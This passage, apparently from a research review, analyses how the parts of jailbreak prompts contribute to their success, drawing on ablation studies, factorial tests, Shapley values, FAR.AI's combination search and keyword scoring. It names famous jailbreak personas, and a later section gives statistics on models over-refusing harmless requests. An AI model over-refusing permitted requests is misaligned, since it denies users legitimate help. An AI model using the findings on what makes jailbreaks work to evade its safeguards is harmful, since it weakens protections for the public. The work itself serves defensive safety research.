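Removing the demand for detail made the worst answers less detailed but did much less to bring refusals back. Researchers therefore need more than one outcome measure. If they looked only at the success rate, this component would look minor, even though it affects how useful a reply is to an attacker.

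All the queries in this ablation asked for misinformation, a subject on which the models were relatively easy to jailbreak. In the main tests, the average success rate for misinformation was between 31% and 40%, depending on the type of jailbreak prompt, compared with 4% to 16% for explicit content. A component that makes little difference for misinformation might matter more for a subject on which the models are harder to jailbreak. Yu and colleagues also tested the components of only one prompt, and they suggest extending the work to more prompts and more features.

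The JailbreakLens case study also found that the character description mattered. The user was a doctoral student in machine-learning security who had helped label the prompts. After running each query-template pair three times on GPT-3.5, the student chose a successful role-play template and tried deleting, rewording and replacing its components. Deleting or replacing the character description reduced success much more than doing the same to any other component. A few other templates gave similar results.

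The student then did the reverse and gave a weak template a new character description, which raised its success rate to more than half on the selected queries. This shows that successful prompts not only depend on character description, but that adding it can also strengthen a weak one. However, Feng and colleagues give no numerical effect for each component, and one person chose the templates, the queries and the changes.

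These two studies also both tested GPT-3.5 and drew prompts from the same sharing website, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for a general rule about jailbreak prompts. They may instead have found a weakness of that model or a habit of the people who wrote for that website.

### One component, different models

In 2026, an independent researcher published ablation results for a reusable jailbreak prompt with six components. To limit misuse, the researcher identified the components only by number. Each test removed one component and kept the rest as close to the original as possible. The models answered without extended reasoning, the setting in which the full prompt had succeeded most often on average.

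The researcher used 179 queries about weapons and cyberattacks in the main evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the replies with Souly and colleagues' rubric, and only a reply with the maximum score of 1 counted as a success.

Removing component 1 eliminated almost all of the jailbreak's success on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2%, but only about half on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it fell from 96% to 47%. If the ablation used all 179 queries, the margin of error on Gemini's 49-point drop is only about 8 points, even without pairing the queries, so chance cannot explain the difference between the models.

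The ranking of the components also differed between models. The researcher lists component 2 as important for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2.5, components 2, 3 and 4 for Gemini 3 Flash, and component 5 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who tested the prompt on only one model would have missed some of these dependencies.

The results on Claude 3.7 Sonnet also show why ablation effects are not shares of a prompt's success. Removing component 1 eliminates 98 of the 100 points, yet the researcher considers component 2 vital on the same model. Both can be true if the prompt fails whenever either component is missing.

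Component 6 made no difference, although the researcher had expected it to help explain why models did not refuse. One possible reason is that the prompt succeeded so often on some models that removing a useful component might barely lower its success rate. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the full prompt succeeded only 72% of the time on Gemini 3 Flash and 56% on Gemini 3 Pro, so the rate could have clearly risen or fallen. Another component may have had the same effect, or component 6 may have been unnecessary. Either way, even the person who wrote the prompt could not tell by reading it which parts mattered.

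Under the strict definition of success, removing a component could turn a success into a failure just by making a highly specific answer slightly vaguer. Yu and colleagues would still have counted that answer as a success, because they counted every reply that wasn't a refusal. A 49-point drop on the strict measure may therefore include many replies that still gave some harmful information.

The researcher estimates that about 1% of the scored successes were misclassified, far too few to explain the largest effects. It matters more that the researcher tested only one version of the prompt and did not repeat the ablations on the most recent models. Because of the redaction, outside readers also cannot check whether each deletion removed only what was intended, although AI safety institutes and affected developers can request the full details.

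### Is it the component or the length?

Deleting a component always shortens the prompt. If longer prompts are more likely to succeed, a long component could look important only because of its length.

Yu and colleagues found some evidence that longer jailbreak prompts succeed more often. Across their prompts, the correlation between the number of tokens and the success rate was 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the number of tokens and the harmfulness score was 0.22. Both correlations are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. Length accounts for only about 4% of the variation in success rates.

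The correlation between prompt length and success also does not show that length causes success. Prompts that disguised the request as research or a joke averaged 47 tokens and had an average success rate of 21%. Those that asked the model to simulate another AI system averaged 434 tokens and 27%, but they also used a different technique. Longer prompts generally have room for more components, so length may only indicate how many components a prompt contains.

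This problem especially affects character descriptions. In the JailbreakLens case study, the description sometimes took up a large part of the prompt, so deleting it removed much more text than deleting a short rule did. Replacing it also reduced success sharply, which suggests that length is not the only explanation. But the tool did not keep the replacement to the same length, so this test does not fully separate the effect of length from that of content.

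The 2026 ablation paper did not fully separate content from length either, but it gives two reasons to think content mattered more. First, the ranking of components changed from model to model. If length alone explained the results, the longest component would matter most in every model. Second, some large deletions had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash. These are good reasons to reject length as the sole cause, but it could still have made a smaller contribution, which might vary between models.

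To test whether deleting a component lowers the success rate by removing its content or by shortening the prompt, researchers could compare the full prompt, the prompt without the component, and the prompt with neutral text of the same length in the component's place. If the neutral text restores the success rate, length is the likely cause; otherwise, the missing content is. Researchers would need to try several neutral passages, because any one of them might distract the model or move an important instruction further from the query. None of the four studies used neutral text to restore the length after a deletion.

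### Broken prompts and sentences with several jobs

Deletion can also leave a prompt that no longer makes sense. If a later rule in the harbour prompt told the model to answer as Marta would, cutting her description would leave a reference to an unknown person. The reply might then be worse because the prompt is incoherent, rather than because the deleted text had weakened refusal. Feng and colleagues warn that deletion usually lowers success at least a little for this reason. They recommend looking at the size of each drop instead of assuming that any drop shows the component matters.

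Researchers can check an altered template with a harmless question, such as Wei and colleagues' unicorn question. If a model answers correctly with the full template but not with the altered one, the alteration has probably damaged the prompt. The check can also reveal problems with the original template, as when Claude v1.3 failed the question under two role-play templates. Wei and colleagues report that it refused harmless questions in such cases, so it seems to have been reacting to the role-play itself.

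A harmless question with a one-word answer is an easy test, though, and a damaged prompt might pass it but still fail on a complicated request. Researchers can learn more by recording refusals, confused replies and weak answers separately. Otherwise, the effect of confused replies on the results depends on how each study defines success. A rambling reply with no useful content would count as a success under Yu and colleagues' measure but as a failure under the strict measure of the 2026 ablation. Deleting the same component could therefore lower the measured success rate in one study but not in the other.

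The hardest problem is that one sentence may serve several purposes. If a scene description also implies what a character is like, deleting it removes both the scene and the hint about character. The same can be true of a name. Yu and colleagues found that changing the name of the character who asked the questions reduced success slightly more than changing the name of the model's character. They suggest that the original name, that of a historical figure known for ruthlessness, also conveyed something about the character's morals. Replacing it with an ordinary name removes that association while still identifying the speaker.

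Careful replacements can separate some of these jobs. In the harbour prompt, a researcher could keep the blunt townspeople but change the town to a mountain village, then restore the harbour and make the townspeople polite. If only the second change affected the replies, the description of the people would matter more than the place. Wei and colleagues took the same approach with their greeting, which kept the instruction to use a fixed opening but removed the promise of help. Each suspected job needs its own replacement, so researchers can't design tests for jobs that nobody has thought of.

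## Testing parts in combination

Removing one component at a time can badly mislead researchers when components interact, that is, when the effect of one depends on which others are present. A component may work only alongside another, or it may look useless because another does the same job.

### How removal tests go wrong

Suppose researchers test two parts of a prompt, A and B. They send the same queries with neither part, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. The table gives invented success rates for two such prompts.

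| Case | Neither part | A only | B only | Both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy | 5% | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| Redundancy | 5% | 60% | 60% | 62% |

In the synergy case, each part has little effect without the other. Removing B lowers the success rate from 60% to 10%, a drop of 50 points, and removing A lowers it to 15%, a drop of 45. These drops add up to 95 points, although the two parts together raised the success rate by only 55. Treating them as shares of the prompt's success would therefore count much of the gain twice.

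In the redundancy case, removing either part lowers success by only 2 points. With separate samples of 50 queries for each version, the margin of error would be about 19 points, so a removal test would probably miss the drop. The researchers might conclude that neither part matters, although either one alone raises success by 55 points. Redundancy could be why component 6 made no difference in the six-component ablation.

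The two cases call for different defences. If a developer made the model ignore one part of the synergistic prompt, the success rate would fall to 15% or less. Doing the same to the redundant prompt would leave its success rate at 60%, so the developer would have to make the model ignore both parts.

### Measuring an interaction

To detect interactions, researchers can use a full-factorial design, which tests every combination of the parts. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), a study of instructions for writing code, defines an interaction as the difference between the actual result and the sum of the separate effects. For two parts, this is

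interaction = both − A only − B only + neither

The interaction is 60 − 10 − 15 + 5 = 40 points in the synergy case and 62 − 60 − 60 + 5 = −53 points in the redundancy case. Zero would mean that the effects add up. The interaction also equals a part's removal effect minus what the part adds alone. For part A in the synergy case, that is 45 − 5 = 40 points.

Some statisticians halve this number. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of methods for medical trials, includes a convention that would make the interaction in the synergy case 20 points. Readers therefore need to check which formula each study uses before comparing them.

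Success rates also cannot exceed 100%, which forces some interactions to be negative. In the redundancy case, adding two effects of 55 points to a baseline of 5% predicts a rate of 115%, so at least 15 points of the negative interaction were unavoidable. Another method assumes that each part gives the prompt an independent chance of success. It predicts 83% for the redundant prompt and 19% for the synergistic one. The actual rates were 62% and 60%, far enough from these predictions that the labels "redundant" and "synergistic" still fit. With a smaller interaction, the choice of method could determine whether the parts seem to help or hinder each other.

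An interaction is harder to measure than a removal effect because it is calculated from four success rates, each with its own error. With 50 separate queries for each combination, the 40-point interaction has a margin of error of about 20 points. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 780 queries per combination.

Synergy can arise simply because a system has several defences. Suppose a request must get past an input filter and then the model's own refusal training, and 10% of requests pass each defence. One part of the prompt raises the pass rate at the filter to 80%, another raises the pass rate at the model to 75%, and neither affects the other defence. If the two defences act independently, the overall success rate is 1% with neither part, about 8% with either one alone, and 60% with both. Each part appears to have little effect alone because the other defence still stops most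 requests.

### Dividing the gain between the parts

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the contributors. It is a part's average contribution over all the orders in which the parts could be added. With two parts, there are only two orders. For the synergy case, they give:

| Order | What A adds | What B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 5 points | 50 points |
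| B, then A | 45 points | 10 points |
| Average | 25 points | 30 points |

The values add up to 55 points, the whole gain. In the redundancy case, each part adds 55 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes second, so each has a value of 28.5, the average, and the two values add up to the full 57-point gain. Removal effects don't necessarily add up to the whole gain. In this case they total only 4 points, because removing either part alone loses 2.

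Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, give the general formula. Let n be the number of parts, S any set of parts that leaves out part i, |S| the number of parts in that set, and v(S) the result with only those parts present. Then

value of part i = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of orders in which the parts in S, and no others, come before part i.

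An exact calculation needs the success rate for every combination of parts. Six parts that can each be present or absent make 2⁶ = 64 conditions, compared with seven for a removal test. With the 179 queries from the six-component study, testing every combination would take 11,456 replies instead of 1,253. If researchers also tested a shortened version of each part, there would be 729 conditions. Zhou and colleagues measure only a sample of combinations and train a small model to predict the rest, so their values are estimates.

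Shapley values also don't show whether parts are synergistic or redundant. They are 25 and 30 in the synergy case, and 28.5 for each part in the redundancy case. These values are similar, but blocking one part would nearly defeat the first prompt and barely affect the second. Researchers should therefore also publish the success rate of each combination.

The values also depend on which result researchers divide. To find out which attacks help developers most, Zhou and colleagues measured how much safer a model became when its defence used examples of each attack. In one test with ten kinds of attack, this ranking had a correlation of only 0.215 with a ranking by success rate. One kind that never succeeded against the undefended model ranked second for usefulness to the defence.

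### An interaction in role-play prompts

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) ran a full-factorial test on real jailbreak prompts in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They wrote four role-play templates and divided each into the same three parts. They tested all eight combinations of keeping or removing these parts on four open models, without changing the wording or order of the remaining text. The queries were 457 harmful requests from two public collections.

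Without Z, adding X to a prompt with Y raised the rate of harmful answers by 38.4 points, and adding Y to a prompt with X raised it by 53.7. Chowdhury and colleagues put the interaction between X and Y at 35.0 points, so X alone added only about 3 points and Y alone about 19, while the two together added about 57. Splitting that combined gain with the Shapley method gives 20.9 points to X and 36.2 to Y.

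Adding Z made X and Y overlap slightly instead of reinforcing each other, with an interaction of −9.2 points. Z added 12.4 points to a prompt that already had X and Y, and a removal test on the full prompt would detect only this gain. But if Z alone did not make the models more cautious, the published averages imply that it added an average of at least 28 points to prompts that had only X or only Y. Z seems to have partly replaced whichever of the two was missing.

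The interaction estimates have more decimal places than their precision justifies, because they could change considerably depending on how the researchers label ambiguous replies. They are also averages over four models, two sets of requests and four templates, so a single model may behave differently. Each part was a fixed passage of text, so the test did not separate the effect of a part's content from the effect of added length.

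### Chaining two rewrites

Combining techniques is harder when each one rewrites the whole request. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite 520 harmful requests with 12 simple techniques. They then applied the techniques in pairs, with the second rewriting the output of the first. The order can change the final text, so the 12 techniques make 132 ordered pairs. This dependence on order is also a problem for the Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which parts are added but assumes that each set of parts has a single success rate.

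The targets were three older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model. Most of the techniques were weak when used alone, with average success rates of 14.8%, 7.0% and 11.9% on these models. One exception succeeded between 47% and 70% of the time.

A second rewrite can erase the first, and the prompt then no longer tests a combination. Bugnot and colleagues therefore used a separate classifier for each technique to check whether it was still recognisable in the final text. Both techniques had to pass this check. On 266 prompts that people had labelled, the classifiers were right 91.67% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, they would judge both techniques correctly in about 84% of prompts.

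Often, the two changes did not both remain in the prompt. Rewrites that scrambled or encoded the text tended to disrupt the next one, while rewrites that changed the argument or framing usually allowed another. Keeping both changes did not guarantee success. In one group of pairs, both remained in an average of 338 of the 520 prompts, but the average success rate for those prompts was only 0.76%.

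Bugnot and colleagues called a pair synergistic if its success rate was higher than that of the better technique alone. A pair can meet this definition without having a positive interaction. The invented redundant prompt would qualify, because 62% is higher than 60%, although its interaction is −53 points. The definition helps an attacker decide whether to add a technique, but it doesn't show that two techniques reinforce each other. It does prevent the common mistake of calling a pair synergistic because it beats its weaker member. Many pairs that included the strongest technique did that easily, yet did worse than the strongest technique alone.

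For each model, the researchers excluded pairs in which both changes survived in fewer prompts than the median for all pairs. About 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) then met their definition of synergy. Roughly half of the pairs passed the filter, so the share among those was about twice as high. No pair outperformed the better of its two changes on all three models.

These counts could also be too high or too low because Bugnot and colleagues measured each pair only on prompts where both changes survived, but measured the single techniques on all 520 requests. Suppose a technique succeeds on 10% of all requests but on 20% of those where both changes survive. A pair that succeeds on 15% of the surviving prompts would count as synergistic, even though the single technique did better on the same requests. Recalculating the single-technique rates for each surviving group would correct this.

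Combining techniques by hand does not always help. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, the most effective pair succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, about the same rate as one of the two techniques achieved overall.

### FAR.AI's search through combinations

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, used a much larger set of techniques for its *AI Security Leaderboard* in July 2026 (Timm, Struppek and colleagues). It took the 67 techniques mostly from public sources. Each attack began with one of 23 strategies that carried the harmful request. The researchers could then add other instructions, one change to the form of the text, and a follow-up message. They allowed only one change of form because combining several tended to produce prompts that models could not read. Bugnot and colleagues similarly found that rewrites could interfere with each other.

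These rules allow more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 chosen at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The targets were the current flagship models from four companies, along with any filters the companies ran around them.

The queries covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues first tested each combination on eight queries in a subject area. If it succeeded on at least half, they tested it on 24 new ones with the same pass mark. They then tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 queries in that area, and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of them in at least one area.

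| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues report that expert guidance produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random combination. The success rates differ even more, because only half as many expert-guided combinations were tested. An expert-guided combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expert-guided combinations also worked more often in three or more subject areas.

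FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports "hundreds of reliable jailbreaks" against the two weakest models and says that each model was broken for under $300. Both statements match the technical report, but most of the jailbreaks came from the expert's search, while the cost estimates come from the random search. The announcement also describes a $58 attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject area. The technical report contradicts this, since neither search found a universal jailbreak in biology for that model.

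Counting combinations also overstates the number of separate weaknesses, because two successful prompts may share most of their techniques and differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the result. Timm and colleagues allow for this overlap in their cost estimates. They divide the number of techniques two combinations share by the number of distinct techniques across both, so two combinations of four techniques with three in common have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. The counts of 63 and 385 in the table don't include this correction.

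The judge probably missed some successful jailbreaks, since on 600 replies that people had labelled, it missed 23.6% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the others as harmful. At those rates, a combination that truly worked on 90% of queries would appear to work on only 69%, below the 75% threshold. The judge probably missed harmful answers from the strongest combinations less often, since hundreds of those combinations did meet the threshold.

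The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong evidence that these systems resist this kind of attack better than the other two, but successful combinations could still exist. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. That would be 300,000 of the 100 million combinations, provided the sample represents the whole set fairly. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that change in response to a model's replies, which they consider especially effective against well-defended systems.

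The random pool still shows defenders how often a typical combination succeeds, which a list of the best attacks cannot. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) argues that reporting only an attack's most successful version hides how typical that success is. On Grok 4.5, almost 94% of random combinations did not qualify as universal jailbreaks, which the expert's results would not show.

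### What a search reveals about one technique

Timm and colleagues used the random pool to estimate the lift of each technique:

lift = success rate of combinations with the technique − success rate of combinations without it

The researchers chose the added techniques independently, so combinations with and without a given technique should have a similar mix of other techniques. A difference in success between the two groups is therefore reasonable evidence that the technique itself matters. The five techniques that the expert favoured most relative to random selection all had positive lift. Five that the expert avoided had little lift or reduced success.

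Lift is still an average over the combinations in the pool. In the invented synergy case, A adds 5 points without B and 45 points with it. If half of the combinations contain B, A's lift is 25 points, the same as its Shapley value. If only one combination in 20 contains B, A's lift is 7 points. A technique that works well only with another, rarely included technique can therefore look unimportant, even in a random search.

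The 1,000 random combinations are enough to estimate the average effect of many techniques, but too few to measure how most specific pairs interact. Each of the 23 main strategies appeared in about 43 combinations. If each of the 17 changes of form was as likely as no change at all, a particular strategy and a particular change would have appeared together only two or three times.

Almost none of the techniques works in isolation, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's published notes on an interview with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave. The lift estimates can't confirm this, because they come from prompts that also contain other techniques. Gleave's claim doesn't conflict with the low rate of synergy in Bugnot and colleagues' study, which joined two rewrites without choosing pairs that were likely to work together, while FAR.AI's expert could add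 several compatible parts to one main strategy. In both studies, most combinations chosen without such judgement did poorly.

The expert's results are much less useful for judging a single technique. The expert kept reusing techniques with a good record and left out those that seemed weak, so a mediocre technique could have a high success rate because it usually appeared with good ones. If a technique appeared in nearly all of the expert's combinations, there would also be too few prompts without it for a fair comparison.

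Comparing the two pools shows that the expert's choices mattered, but not why. The expert may have picked better techniques, matched them more skilfully, or both. The average success rates of random and expert-guided attacks had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of a vulnerable model with a subject area. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak areas more effectively instead of finding new ones. But that correlation compares subject areas, so it doesn't show that the same techniques were responsible in both pools. Researchers could find out by retesting a sample of the expert's successful combinations with parts removed, singly and in groups.

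## Scoring individual words

A component can contain dozens of words, and only a few of them may account for its effect. The easiest way to look for these words is to check existing results for how well prompts containing each word performed, but this doesn't show what the word itself does. Experiments that add or replace one word provide better evidence, and most of them concern words that make a model refuse.

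### How JailbreakLens scores a word

The JailbreakLens tool splits each prompt into words and drops very common ones such as "the". Feng and colleagues then calculate how important each remaining word k is to a prompt p:

importance(k, p) = TF-IDF(k, p) × similarity(k, p)

TF-IDF is a standard measure of how characteristic a word is of one text in a collection. It is high when the word appears often in that text and in few others. To measure similarity, an embedding model converts the word and the whole prompt into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, and the tool compares the two lists. A word therefore has high importance if its TF-IDF is high and its meaning is close to that of the prompt.

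Neither factor depends on how the target model replied. Importance describes the text, and a word could have the highest importance in a prompt that never works. The results come in through a separate performance score:

performance(k) = sum of [importance(k, p) × performance(p)] / sum of importance(k, p)

Both sums cover only the prompts that contain the word. A prompt's performance is the percentage of its replies in each of the four outcome classes, from full refusal to full compliance.

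Suppose, with invented numbers, that three prompts contain the same word. Its importance is 0.6 in the first, 0.3 in the second and 0.1 in the third, and their full-compliance rates are 20%, 70% and 90%. The word's full-compliance score is

0.6 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 42%

The plain average of the three rates is 60%. The weighted score is lower because the word is most characteristic of the prompt with the lowest success rate. Weighting is a reasonable way to discount passing mentions, but it assumes that a word affects the model more in prompts where it is more characteristic. A rule that appears once in a long template could still determine whether the jailbreak succeeds.

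The tool plots each word in a square with one outcome class at each corner. Words associated mostly with one class are easy to find near its corner, but a position in the centre is ambiguous. A word appears there if replies to the prompts containing it were split evenly among all four classes, or evenly between two classes at opposite corners.

### Words that appear together

If only one prompt contains a word, each sum has a single term and the weight cancels:

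performance(k) = importance(k, p) × performance(p) / importance(k, p) = performance(p)

Every word found only in that prompt therefore gets the same score. If the harmless harbour prompt were the only one in a collection to mention "ferry", "captain" and "knots", and it succeeded on 80% of queries, all three words would score 80%, even though deleting any of them might not change the success rate. TF-IDF also gives rare words more weight, so the tool may display some of these uninformative scores prominently.

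Words that appear in several prompts have a milder version of the same problem. A word's compliance score lies between the lowest and highest compliance rates of the prompts that contain it. If two words always appear in the same prompts, their scores can differ only because of the weights, which do not depend on the replies. People who write jailbreak prompts often copy from one another, so a character's name, a description of that character and a ban on apologies may spread together. If the prompts work, all the words in those passages score well, including any that contribute nothing to the prompts' success.

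A security engineer interviewed by Feng and colleagues warned that the keyword analysis would be less effective with only a few prompts, and suggested adding an outside list of suspicious words. With more prompts, fewer words would be unique to one prompt, but the analysis still couldn't separate the effects of words that always appear together. An outside list would give researchers more words to examine, but wouldn't show whether those words affect the model.

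### Why famous characters scored badly

The doctoral student in the GPT-3.5 case study found the well-known character names "AIM" ("always intelligent and Machiavellian") and "DAN" ("do anything now") near the full-refusal corner. Words about disregarding rules or producing controversial material were near full compliance.

The student thought the famous characters had scores near full refusal because the model had been trained to be wary of them. Developers build safeguards around well-known prompts, so a name may score low because prompts containing it once worked well enough to attract attention. If so, the low score doesn't show that the character was a weak technique, or that the model would resist a similar character with a new name. Other role-play templates still worked in the same case study.

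The score also doesn't show that the model was responding to the name. It may have been responding to other phrases in these widely copied prompts. Researchers could test this by changing only the name in a prompt that has stopped working. If the prompt starts working again, the name was triggering the refusals. Yu and colleagues changed the names only in a prompt that still worked, so their results don't show whether the name triggers refusals.

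To check the high-scoring words in this case study, the student inserted a new character description containing them into a weak template, which strengthened it. But the description was a whole sentence that also gave the character a new attitude and lengthened the prompt, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the words. Rewording the sentence without them would have been a better test. The student's conclusion was about the strategy behind the words, which fits this evidence better than a claim about the words themselves.

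### Words that are typical of jailbreak prompts

Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, studied which words distinguish jailbreak prompts from ordinary ones. Their main source contained 1,405 jailbreak prompts and 13,735 ordinary prompts, and they added the 78 prompts Liu and colleagues had collected. They used KeyBERT, a program that picks out the words closest in meaning to the whole text, and counted how often it chose each word.

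The most common keywords in the jailbreak prompts were "ChatGPT" (237 times), "AI" (133) and "OpenAI" (107). "DAN" appeared 62 times, "character" 55, "ethics" 44 and "guidelines" 32. "ChatGPT" was also a keyword in ordinary prompts, but mentions of OpenAI and ethics were more typical of jailbreak prompts. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that text about a model's developer and its rules could indicate a jailbreak attempt.

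Word frequencies can separate jailbreak prompts from other prompts quite well. One of the researchers' classifiers used only TF-IDF scores and caught 95.7% of the jailbreak prompts. That figure may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers added reworded copies of prompts to the data before splitting it at random, so versions of the same prompt may have ended up in both the training and test sets.

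These word counts don't separate successful jailbreak prompts from failed ones, because they were made without checking how any model replied. "DAN" was among the most common keywords in jailbreak prompts, yet on GPT-3.5 it was associated with full refusal. A keyword filter based on such a list might catch many attempts, but the list wouldn't show which words made them work. The words on the list also depend on which model the prompts were written for. Prompts for ChatGPT mention ChatGPT and OpenAI, and prompts for another company's model would probably contain other names.

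### Alarming words in harmless requests

Research on over-refusal, where a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, provides stronger evidence about single words. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions, such as how to "kill" a computer process, that use alarming words or touch on sensitive subjects. It also contains 200 unsafe questions that differ from the safe ones as little as possible, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

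Llama 2 refused many of the safe questions, which Röttger and colleagues attributed to "lexical overfitting", or excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended the approach to 340 safe prompts of 12 types and tested newer models. The table shows how often models refused safe prompts in each test. The two tests use different prompts, so small gaps between their results mean little.

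| Test | Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, 2023 | Llama 2 with its original standing instructions | 38% | 21.6% |
| XSTest, 2023 | Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% |
| XSTest, 2023 | GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| *Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2025 | Qwen2-VL | 23.4% | 4.0% |
| *Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2025 | DeepSeek-Coder | 12.8% | 8.3% |
| *Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2025 | Llama 3.3 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
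| *Beyond Over-Refusal*, 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2% | 2.7% |

*Beyond Over-Refusal* reports a refusal rate of 57.2% for Qwen2-VL in its text, but its results for the separate prompt types average 27.4%, the figure in the table.

The effect of an alarming word depends on the model's system prompt and the type of request. Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14% on the same questions. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 40% of questions that asked what a dangerous thing was, but all four models that Yuan and colleagues tested answered every question of this type, including one about a nerve agent. Yet Qwen2-VL fully refused 48.6% of the safe prompts that asked it to play a role, such as a mage in a fantasy world.

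Yuan and colleagues also marked the word in each prompt that seemed likely to cause a refusal, then tried several ways to find such words automatically, including scoring words using a model's gradients. The marked words are informed guesses, because researchers can't tell which word caused a refusal just by seeing a model refuse the whole prompt.

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, so researchers also need to separate the effects of harmfulness and wording on refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared 480 harmful and harmless prompts, with and without alarming words. Its statistical model implies that harmfulness multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167, while alarming words multiplied them by about 9.

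### Changing one word

When researchers compare different prompts, other differences between the prompts can also affect the results. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, added or replaced single words in the same prompts and tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. The table gives their main results in percentage points, so a fall of 10 points means that refusals went from, say, 60% to 50%.

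| Change | Models | Change in refusal rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an unrelated harmful word to the end of a harmful request | 8 | Up 10 to 49 points | The original request |
| Add a strong trigger word to a harmless request | 1 | Up 37 points | Adding a neutral word |
| Add a word for a playful or literary style to a harmful request | 1 | Down 19 points | Adding a neutral word |
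| Replace the strongest trigger word in a harmless request | 8 | Down 5 to 29 points | The original request |
| Replace an unimportant word in a harmless request | 8 | Down 1 to 5 points | The original request |

The neutral words and the unimportant replacements are controls that the JailbreakLens method lacks. They show that the effects did not come merely from making a prompt longer or editing it. They also guard against relying on intuition about which words matter. The researchers expected 24 words, such as professional and educational terms, to reassure a model, but none of the groups clearly reduced refusals.

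To choose trigger words, Zhang and colleagues scored 71,583 words on one of the models. They added each word to the end of 48 harmless requests that the model tended to refuse, and measured how far the word shifted the model's internal activations in a direction associated with refusal. They scored words in a similar way for the other seven models, then tested 40 words on each model with new prompts. The correlation between a word's score and its effect on refusal ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 across the models, so the scores predicted refusal much better on some models than others.

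Even these scores depend on the surrounding text. The researchers made a second table from harmless requests that the same model normally answered, and its correlation with the original was only 0.32. The word "hack" fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th. So a single list of trigger words would be incomplete even for one model.

An added word can also change what a prompt asks for. When the model refused a harmless request with a trigger word attached, it treated that word as part of the request 98.6% of the time. When a style word was added, it answered in that style. Some of the refusals may therefore have been reasonable, since the added word made the request odd and could make it seem to be about sexual violence, for example. The experiment shows that one word can change the outcome, but it doesn't show that the model ignored the word's meaning.

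Replacing a word with a synonym should avoid this problem, but only if the meaning stays the same. A separate model judged that 33% of the edits to trigger words in the table's harmless requests kept the request's meaning. A more lenient model put the figure at 53%. Both accepted more than 80% of the edits to unimportant words. No person checked the edits. When Zhang and colleagues kept only edits that both models accepted, replacing the trigger word still lowered refusals by 5 to 20 points. Changes in meaning may therefore explain part of the original effect, but probably not all of it.

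The researchers also replaced the alarming word in harmful requests. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but the share of replies that a separate classifier judged harmful rose by at most 4 points, so many of the additional answers evidently contained little or no harmful content. Counting refusals alone would make the change look much more dangerous than it was, as with Souly and colleagues' empty jailbreaks.

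These results suggest that a jailbreak prompt may succeed partly because its writer left certain words out. The rhymed requests that got past refusal in Sorokoletova and colleagues' test, for example, had lost trigger words. JailbreakLens cannot detect such omissions because it scores only the words that are present.

### How training creates trigger words

Safety training may cause this sensitivity by repeatedly pairing certain wording with the same refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested part of this explanation by varying the replies in 256 training examples about harmful requests. In one version, each reply began with a stock refusal and then explained what was wrong with the request. In another, each reply contained only the explanation.

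Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of XSTest's safe questions after training on the full replies and 71% after training on the explanations alone, while Mistral 7B answered 49% and 75%. With either kind of training, both models answered at most 6% of the requests in each of two harmful sets, though the rate was slightly higher without the stock refusal in three of the four comparisons. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the reply raised Llama's rate on the safe questions to 60%. Because the requests were the same each time, the form of the refusals must have affected how the models treated harmless questions with alarming words. Kim and Kim think models easily associate a stock phrase with surface wording, while an explanation directs them towards the reason for refusing.

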